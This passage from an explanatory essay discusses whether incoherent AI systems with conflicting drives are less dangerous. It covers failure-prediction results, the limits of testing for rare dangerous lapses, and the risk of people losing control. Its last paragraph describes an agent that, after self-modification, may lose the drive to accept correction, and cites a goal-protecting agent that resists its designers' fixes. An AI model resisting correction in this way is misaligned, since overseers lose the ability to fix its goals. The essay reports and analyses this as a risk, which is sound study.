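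*How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined uncertainty within single attempts, as measured by the probabilities of each token. It covered 23 combinations of models and tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. In 14 combinations, early signs of uncertainty predicted failure best, which suggests that the model committed to a wrong path near the start. In the other nine, the signs kept accumulating to the end. The evidence for early commitment was statistically weak in most of the 14. If the pattern is real, a model may follow one mistaken approach throughout an attempt and a different one in the next. Error-incoherence would then be high even though the model was consistent within each attempt.

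### What surviving conflict would mean for risk

A system that keeps its conflicting drives would be less likely to spend years gathering resources for one purpose. Grace compares such an agent to two people who want to go to different places and keep changing who steers. They cover less ground in any direction than either would alone. If the danger from AI comes mainly from relentless pursuit of a wrong goal, this wasted effort is reassuring.

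Incoherence is less reassuring if the system is very capable. By Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb, a system that is 100 times as capable as a person but only 10% coherent would still apply ten times as much capability to its aims as a perfectly coherent person. He also finds it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of such systems.

Erratic systems can do serious harm without any lasting aim. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Testing is a poor way to catch rare lapses. A system that does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, on average, has about a 90% chance of passing 100 test runs, but will fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. Hägele and colleagues still worry about systems that consistently pursue a goal their training rewarded by mistake,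 since averaging or more careful reasoning won't remove that kind of error.

Conflicts between drives may also be temporary. Developers who test a system with several drives learn how it behaves while those drives share control. If the system later gains the means to rewrite itself or design a successor, one drive may take over, and the developers won't be able to tell from the tests which one it will be. The drive that loses could be the one that made the system willing to accept correction. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic agent, which protects its goals, would also resist its designers' attempts to fix a misspecified utility function.
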